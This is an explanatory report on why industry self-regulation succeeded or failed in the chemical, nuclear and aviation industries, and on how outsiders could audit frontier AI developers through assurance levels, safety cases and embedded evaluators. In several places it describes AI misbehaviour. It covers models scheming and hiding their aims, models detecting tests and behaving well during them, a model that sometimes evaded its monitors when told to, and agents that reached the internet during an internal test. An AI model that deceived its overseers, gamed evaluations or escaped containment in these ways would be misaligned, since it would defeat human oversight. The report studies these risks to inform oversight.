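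The association trusted companies to set their own targets. Its pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody outside had to verify the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

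King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies. Between 130 and 160 of these companies belonged to the programme, and the rest were the comparison group. After weighting each chemical by its toxicity, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

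Companies that polluted more than was typical for their size and type were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by about one eighteenth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme made its members worse, because this gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. They did not find that the programme made its members better in either test.

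The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but improvement sped up mostly among non-members. By King and Lenox's measure, the yearly improvement among non-members was about 11 percentage points higher after the programme began than before, while among members it was only about 2 points higher (0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017). One possible reason is that activists and officials turned their attention to companies that had not joined. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

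A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found less favourable results. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, while pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year.

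The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In the published version of *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership had reduced serious accidents at work by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, the companies restrained themselves where they stood to lose, and did much less about risks they could pass on to others.

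Responsible Care also appears to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up the programme. Companies can have a strong interest in protecting their shared reputation and still do little about the pollution that damaged it.

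The industry eventually accepted outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry responded to the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a new security programme with third-party verification. The industry made outside certification compulsory for all members in 2005, but Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found no significant change afterwards in how fast members' emissions fell compared with those of other plants. An auditor who checks that a company has the right procedures may not find out whether it pollutes less.

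### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licensed and inspected reactors, while the companies trusted INPO to push them beyond the legal minimum.

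The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to each nuclear plant about every two years. They watch the operators at work and rate the plant. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it shows chief executives how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer also sees the ratings and can charge the owner of a badly rated plant more. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the companies "hostages of each other" because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

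Shame alone was not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant kept running until 1987, when the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered it to close. INPO then told the owner's directors that their managers were to blame, and the chief executive soon left. King and Lenox, who draw on Rees, report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a member, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown. Companies therefore knew that the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could act if their colleagues' disapproval did not work.

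The insurers were a weaker threat than they may seem. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. He also points out that insurance and direct regulation were both in place before the Three Mile Island accident and did not prevent it.

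No American reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, and Rees gives INPO much of the credit. INPO's effect is hard to judge because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. The system has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a hole in the reactor vessel's lid that both INPO and the NRC had overlooked. Acid had eaten through most of the lid's thickness, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

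### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its work, because it has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its employees would act on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 employees had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016.

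Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had begun selling a more efficient rival. It wanted the MAX to handle like older 737s so that pilots would not need expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if they did need it. Boeing therefore added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's involvement. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far as first planned, but the software could still act on a reading from a single sensor.

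In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX, on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate.

Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA inside the company. In a 2016 internal survey cited in the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees may have been sincere about safety, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

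The committee also criticised the FAA. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It issued a warning to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA had the information and the legal power to ground the MAX, but did so only after the second crash, when most other countries already had.

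The United States later grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing dismissed its chief executive. Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. A jury acquitted the only employee who stood trial.

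Boeing had strong selfish reasons to avoid the crashes, which cost it far more than a second sensor would have. Those reasons did not protect passengers, because the people making the decisions did not think such losses were likely.

### When self-regulation is more than symbolic

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied why some organisations keep a promise to police themselves and others don't. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of these facilities had committed to finding and reporting their own violations, and Short and Toffel compared the conditions under which such commitments led to better compliance.

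Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep theirs, so self-regulation works worst for the companies that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of people's wish to do right but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

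In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King summarises his research and gives outside pressure a larger role. He thinks effective programmes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and on someone impartial to check compliance. The two accounts are compatible if companies stay honest when they generally expect the law to step in, while a company that is threatened individually makes a promise only to escape punishment.

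| Case | Number of actors | Shared reputation | What outsiders could observe | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small research community | Strong among scientists | Little at first; more once the NIH reviewed experiments | None in 1974; loss of NIH funding from 1976 |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 companies | Strong | Emissions, by law; not whether members followed the codes | Expulsion, never used in the period studied |
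| INPO | A few dozen companies | Very strong | Peers and the insurer saw the ratings; the public did not | Shame, higher premiums and an NRC shutdown |
| Boeing 737 MAX | One manufacturer with one main rival | Weak, since a crash could help the rival | The FAA could ask for anything but did not know what to ask | Grounding and fines, after the crashes |

### What carries over to frontier AI

Like nuclear power, the frontier AI industry has few companies. Thomas proposes a compulsory industry body under government supervision and expects it to have about a dozen members. Companies in a group that small can watch one another closely. They may also depend on each other's safety, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict all of them. Chemical companies had the same reason to cooperate, but they did so mainly to improve their image.

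In other ways AI developers are much worse placed than the nuclear operators were. An American electricity company in the 1980s usually had a monopoly in its area and charged prices that a regulator had approved, so it could spend more on safety, or tell another company how it had fixed a fault, without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Their position is closer to that of Boeing, whose engineers were under pressure from a rival's sales.

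Reactors and aircraft also had agreed safety standards. An inspector could compare a plant's procedures with established practice, and any aviation engineer could have explained why a powerful system should not depend on one sensor. The FAA failed to apply what the profession already knew. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to align a highly capable AI system. An inspector could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised, but could not confirm that a system that passed them would be safe.

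King and Lenox needed public emissions data to show that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, was not working. They had these data because the law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the program. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If AI developers adopted a similar code, outsiders would currently have no common measure for comparing the companies that signed it with those that did not.

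### Two readings of Asilomar

Asilomar is the most encouraging of these cases, but an encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, notes that people still disagree about its wider meaning. Its admirers think it proves that voluntary restraint works. The biologists stopped before anyone had been hurt, because of a danger they could not measure, and scientists in other countries stopped with them. They were also competing for the credit that goes to the first to publish a discovery. At the conference they realised that they could engineer bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory, which promised to make the research much safer.

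Others think the case differs too much from a commercial race to be a guide. Public agencies paid many of the researchers, who had no products to sell and no investors to satisfy. The statement said that the technique had "as yet" no practical application, and warned that serious problems might arise when industry began using it on a large scale. The moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Few scientists needed to break it to advance their careers, and once the NIH had issued its guidelines, those who broke them could lose funding for their other research.

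Industry's response to the NIH guidelines partly supports each side. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, and Congress considered several bills to cover them but passed none. The drug company Eli Lilly still asked the NIH for permission when it wanted to grow bacteria in large tanks to make insulin. By then biologists had several years of evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and the NIH was relaxing its guidelines. Lilly risked little by asking, because the NIH was likely to approve. An AI developer that finds its newest model more dangerous than the last would have less reason to expect approval.

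## How much of a developer's safety can outsiders check?

Companies in older industries restrained themselves more reliably when outsiders could see what they were doing and act on it. AI developers have begun to give a few outsiders access. Current audits can often catch a careless developer but would probably miss a dishonest one.

### Claims that outsiders can test

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but people outside a company could seldom tell whether it followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", which are statements that could be false and that people can test against evidence. An example is "we stopped this training run on 3 May, and here are the records", whereas "we put safety first" is too vague to test. The evidence only has to make the claim more or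 less likely, not prove or disprove it.

They grouped the ways of supporting such claims under three headings:

- *Institutions*: outside audits, exercises in which people try to make a system misbehave, rewards for reporting flaws, and shared records of incidents.
- *Software*: audit trails that record how a developer built and used a system, methods for training on data while keeping it private, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
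- *Hardware*: secure chips, precise measurement of how much computing a project used, and computing power for academics who want to test industry's claims.

Several of the people who wrote the proposal worked at OpenAI, and they expected verification to help developers as well as the public. A company that could confirm its rivals' precautions would feel less pressure to cut its own. But they accepted that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

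### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check a company's claims and to compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess frontier developers, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

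The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor gets more time and access, and the public has to take less on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor could detect | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says about its own practices |
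| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That these areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
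| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tests of hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an entirely new way round the checks |

A clean report rules out only the problems the audit could have found. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer is hiding something serious, and an audit would detect half of such cases, a clean report lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If the audit would detect nine in ten, a clean report lowers it to about 1 per cent. An AAL-1 audit can detect hardly any intentional concealment, so the chance is still close to 10 per cent after a clean report.

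Sampling also limits AAL-2. If a company has 200 internal systems, four of them dangerous, an auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 35 per cent chance of examining at least one of the four. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all four.

Even a correct finding can mislead people if they apply it too widely, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may examine the public version of a model while a riskier one runs inside the company. Engineers may change a filter or connect a new tool soon after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but guard the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test with some of the usual protections off. An audit of its public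 products would not have covered that test.

### Why the higher levels are not ready

When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

Outside checks are technically difficult because a developer controls its own records. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for all the company's computing power, using logs that the company cannot alter. At AAL-4, the chips would have to provide trustworthy evidence of what they had run, and auditors would take some apart to look for tampering. Related tools have had only small trials. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tested a system that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing their secrets to each other,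 but they have not tested it on a model in commercial use.

Companies would also have to accept much more intrusion. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would pay the auditors, who could read internal communications about safety and follow major decisions as managers made them. Several audit firms would work at the company for years, under an oversight body that could inspect the audit.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. OpenAI has said it is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour, and ten days of that spending would pay for a $5 million audit.

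For now they recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors at both levels assume that the company is not lying. They test whether a well-meaning developer is doing its job properly, which is valuable because several of the failures of 2026 were failures of competence. These audits provide much less protection against a developer with bad intentions.

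### What a safety case needs

An auditor also needs something definite to audit, such as a safety case. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing and deploying AI, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough.

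A safety case starts with a claim, such as "agents in this training run cannot harm anyone outside the company". The developer divides it into smaller claims: the agents cannot reach the internet, monitors will notice if they try, and staff can stop them in time. The developer has to give evidence for each, show that together they establish the main claim, and state the argument's assumptions. OpenAI's safety case had stated the assumption that its agents could not get onto the internet, so when one did on 20 September, the company could tell which part of its argument had failed.

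Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubts that companies will produce strong enough safety cases for the most dangerous systems. Such a case would show that the existential risk a company creates over its whole lifetime is below something like 0.25 per cent. If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, he thinks there is a less than 20 per cent chance that it will make such a case.

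One of his reasons is security. The company would have to protect its models from the most determined operations of the world's best state hackers, and he thinks no AI company is likely to manage this in that time.

His other main reason is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well until it can act on them. Even if nearly all the evidence were favourable, he might still put the chance of scheming at about 3 per cent. The risk would then have to fall another twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent. That reduction could come from control, meaning safeguards that would work even against a scheming model. But he thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold reduction is unachievable unless the company accepts sacrifices that would make it uncompetitive.

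Earlier AI systems could speed up safety research. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate is that they might add the equivalent of six years' work before the most capable systems arrive, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need a strong safety case of their own.

He also does not expect companies to wait until they have one. A pause could last many years, and a company that paused could lose its place at the frontier. He thinks a company notably more responsible than its rivals probably should not pause on these grounds, because it could use its systems to reduce the danger from others. But he expects some companies would stop if their leaders believed the risk was above 50 per cent.

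Greenblatt's figures are personal judgements and assume a short timetable. Someone who thinks scheming unlikely will need less evidence, though he doubts that even people two to four times as optimistic as he is could confidently rule it out. A law that held every developer to the same standard would weaken the competitive reason for going ahead without a safety case. If he is right, a developer not bound by such a law may write a careful safety case, find that it falls short, and carry on.

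### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

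Under the technical guidelines, developers should reduce misalignment by repairing training tasks that a model can cheat on, penalising models that exploit flaws in a test, and tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested. To contain the model, they should have earlier versions attack the isolated environment and every service the model might touch. They should also monitor it live, with a system that pauses the run if nobody responds to an urgent alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to store agents' records where nobody can edit them. This would help an auditor, because a developer could not quietly alter the evidence after an incident.

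The organisational rules go further than most companies' internal reviews. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), someone from another team has to look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report with a separate risk estimate. The training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check that the case is valid, and OpenAI would publish the conclusions of investigations into severe incidents.

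Giving each reviewer a veto is a good defence against the optimism of the team that wants to train the model, but a weaker one against a bias the whole company shares, since all the reviewers work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or its release to customers. In late September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice.

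### Which claims could outsiders confirm?

Some safety claims are harder for outsiders to check than others. The table below covers four claims that developers have made or might make, assuming evaluators have more access than most do today.

| Claim | How outsiders could check it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test and got this result" | Repeat a sample of the tests; inspect records that nobody can edit | That the company disclosed its bad results too, and that the test measures the right thing |
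| "These safeguards are on" | Attack the system; confirm that the audited model is the one customers use; monitor for changes | That other versions, especially internal ones, have similar safeguards |
| "Training has stopped" | Account for all computing power; inspect data centres; interview staff | That the company has no undisclosed computing elsewhere |
| "The model is not deceiving us" | Test its behaviour; read its reasoning; study its internals and training | Whether any of these methods would reveal a capable deceiver |

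An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a test took place. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own evaluations and compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the one on sale. These checks would expose a company that had tested one model and released another, but would not show that the tests were any good.

Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm that training had stopped. The dates of OpenAI's pause in September, for example, come only from OpenAI. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that the company has built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This makes it easier for OpenAI to keep a promise to pause, but doesn't let a rival confirm that it has paused. For that, a rival would need the complete accounting for computing power that Brundage and colleagues expect only at the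 higher levels.

The limits on capability that Altman and Brockman suggested in November run into similar trouble. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a threshold, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th piece of a text with *N* pieces, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

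A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. But the result depends on which text the company uses and how it divides it into pieces. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI based its published figures on its own internal code, so third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Publishing the figures was still a useful step towards a common measure, but regulators could not yet use them to enforce a limit.

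### The claim that the developer cannot establish either

Secrecy is only part of what makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claim that its model is not deceiving anyone. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring at that stage. OpenAI has every record and every version of its models, but an outsider with the same access would face the same gap in scientific knowledge.

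Enough testing can reveal ordinary faults. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 independent tests without a failure, because (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that detects tests and behaves well in them could pass all 30,000 and still be dangerous.

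Auditors can make progress by breaking the question down. Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, agreed in November to spend four months inside OpenAI. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
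4. If a model did reason about subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

Evidence can bear on each of these claims, and a negative finding on any of them would matter a great deal. But the third claim depends on the fourth, since a record without attempted subversion is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed the attempts. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. So Apollo may be able to report that it found no subversion, and how hard it looked, but still be unable to rule it out.

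### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By November both companies had signed agreements, but the terms were very different.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish, while those in the second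 see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has the third tier, which gives it access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company offered them "deep access", including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

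| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
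| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are credible organisations, and no law forced OpenAI to invite them. But thezvi argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The assessors are there for short pilot projects, cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and can talk only to certain people. None has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the main thing the public would want an embedded evaluator to do.

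Anthropic's terms are stronger, but they exclude model architecture, which could matter. Some experts feared that OpenAI's "looped Transformers", a design choice, would make models' reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator who cannot see a model's design may notice that its reasoning is harder to monitor but be unable to identify why.

### What the evaluators say about their own work

Evaluators admit that there is still much they cannot do. After the investigation at OpenAI in August, Greenblatt wrote that he and his colleagues lacked good ways of understanding what large groups of AI agents were doing and why. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose results were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes these admissions as evidence that the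 study was incomplete. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the admissions it quotes came from the investigators themselves.

Developers also have much more power than their evaluators. They choose who evaluates them and decide what to show. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, because the details that would help a competitor are often the ones an assessor needs. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers worried companies would use such restrictions to influence the reviews. Anthropic later became more flexible. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and open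 reporting of limits on access.

Some of the newer agreements deal with secrecy fairly well. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can benefit from this assurance without seeing the redacted material.

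METR also avoids one obvious conflict of interest. It states in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, though developers have given it model access and free usage. It still needs their cooperation, so it has some reason not to offend them. Goodfire's position is more awkward. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and compares Goodfire's role to ordinary contract work.

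Evaluators depend on employees too, because an insider may know which question to ask. Shortly before 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three believe OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI said in a statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that there was a further breach they had not mentioned. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

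Outsiders cannot determine who is right. A company must be able to protect confidential information, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But all three employees had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, and others may now hesitate to speak to an assessor. Whatever happened in this case, a written rule on what staff may tell assessors, with protection for those who follow it, would reduce that risk.

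### The White House accord and the law

OpenAI linked its four assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee a role in oversight. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could meet the auditor commitment with anything from a brief AAL-1 assessment to years of close inspection.

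Laws create firmer duties, but so far they mostly require disclosure.

| Place | Date | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, and report serious incidents |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
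| New York | 1 January 2027 | Similar duties under the RAISE Act, with 72 hours to report an incident |

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which calls for independent evaluators to test the most capable models. The code makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. The European Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

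California's act does not require an independent audit, but developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knowingly publishes a false safety claim, even voluntarily, risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the requirements in California and the European code.

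Courts can also uncover what evaluators miss, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents. In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not had to answer that allegation at trial. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, but OpenAI cannot choose the state's lawyers or limit them to a six-week pilot.

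### Who should employ the auditors?

A developer that pays for its own audit can start without waiting for legislation, but the auditor may go easy on a client it wants to keep. If an auditor has a $5 million contract and a 30 per cent chance of losing it by writing a critical report, honesty costs it $1.5 million on average. If an auditor that covers up a problem has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $30 million to make honesty more profitable. Raising the chance of detection to 30 per cent would lower that threshold to $5 million.

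This is a good argument for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend, a non-profit modelled on the body that supervises financial auditors in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

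Insurers have a more direct reason to find faults, because they lose money when something goes wrong. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that failed an audit, or charge it more. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover when buying from frontier developers. Insurance could work well for moderate accidents, but in a catastrophe the insurer's loss would be tiny compared with the public's. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss is $5 million and the public's is $10 billion. Because its payout is capped, the insurer would have little financial reason to care whether the disaster cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

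Thomas proposes a compulsory industry body under government supervision, which would use what developers know about one another. Engineers at a rival company are likely to recognise a shortcut that an accountant would miss. But they would also have reasons to exaggerate a competitor's faults, or to agree on low standards that suit all the companies, so the government would need to know enough to overrule them.

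A public regulator has the strongest powers. It can demand access from a company that would rather refuse, and it does not depend on that company for income. But it may lack staff who understand the technology, as aviation regulators did with Boeing's software. Freedman and Hadfield's plan for the state to license private verifiers is meant to combine public authority with private expertise. It could work if the state, rather than the developer, decided how much access a verifier gets. If developers kept that power, a licence would make the verifiers look more independent than they were.

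These remedies can support one another. A regulator could require the audit, a supervisory body could inspect the auditors, and an insurer could use the results to set its price. But none of them provides the science needed to confirm that a highly capable model has no hidden aims. Even a regulator with unlimited access could not confirm this, though it could refuse permission until someone found a way.

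### Does verification replace trust or move it?

Supporters of verification hope that the public will eventually be able to rely on evidence instead of a company's character. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that a rich and determined developer was trying to cheat. They would use hardware records to determine whether a training run had exceeded an agreed limit, so the chief executive's sincerity would hardly matter.

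Sceptics reply that the public would then be trusting the auditor instead of the developer. Few people can check an auditor's work on a frontier model, and even AAL-3 assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Audits also currently depend on the developer's cooperation, so a company with something to hide could refuse to take part, pick a more lenient evaluator, or offer its best-behaved model for inspection.

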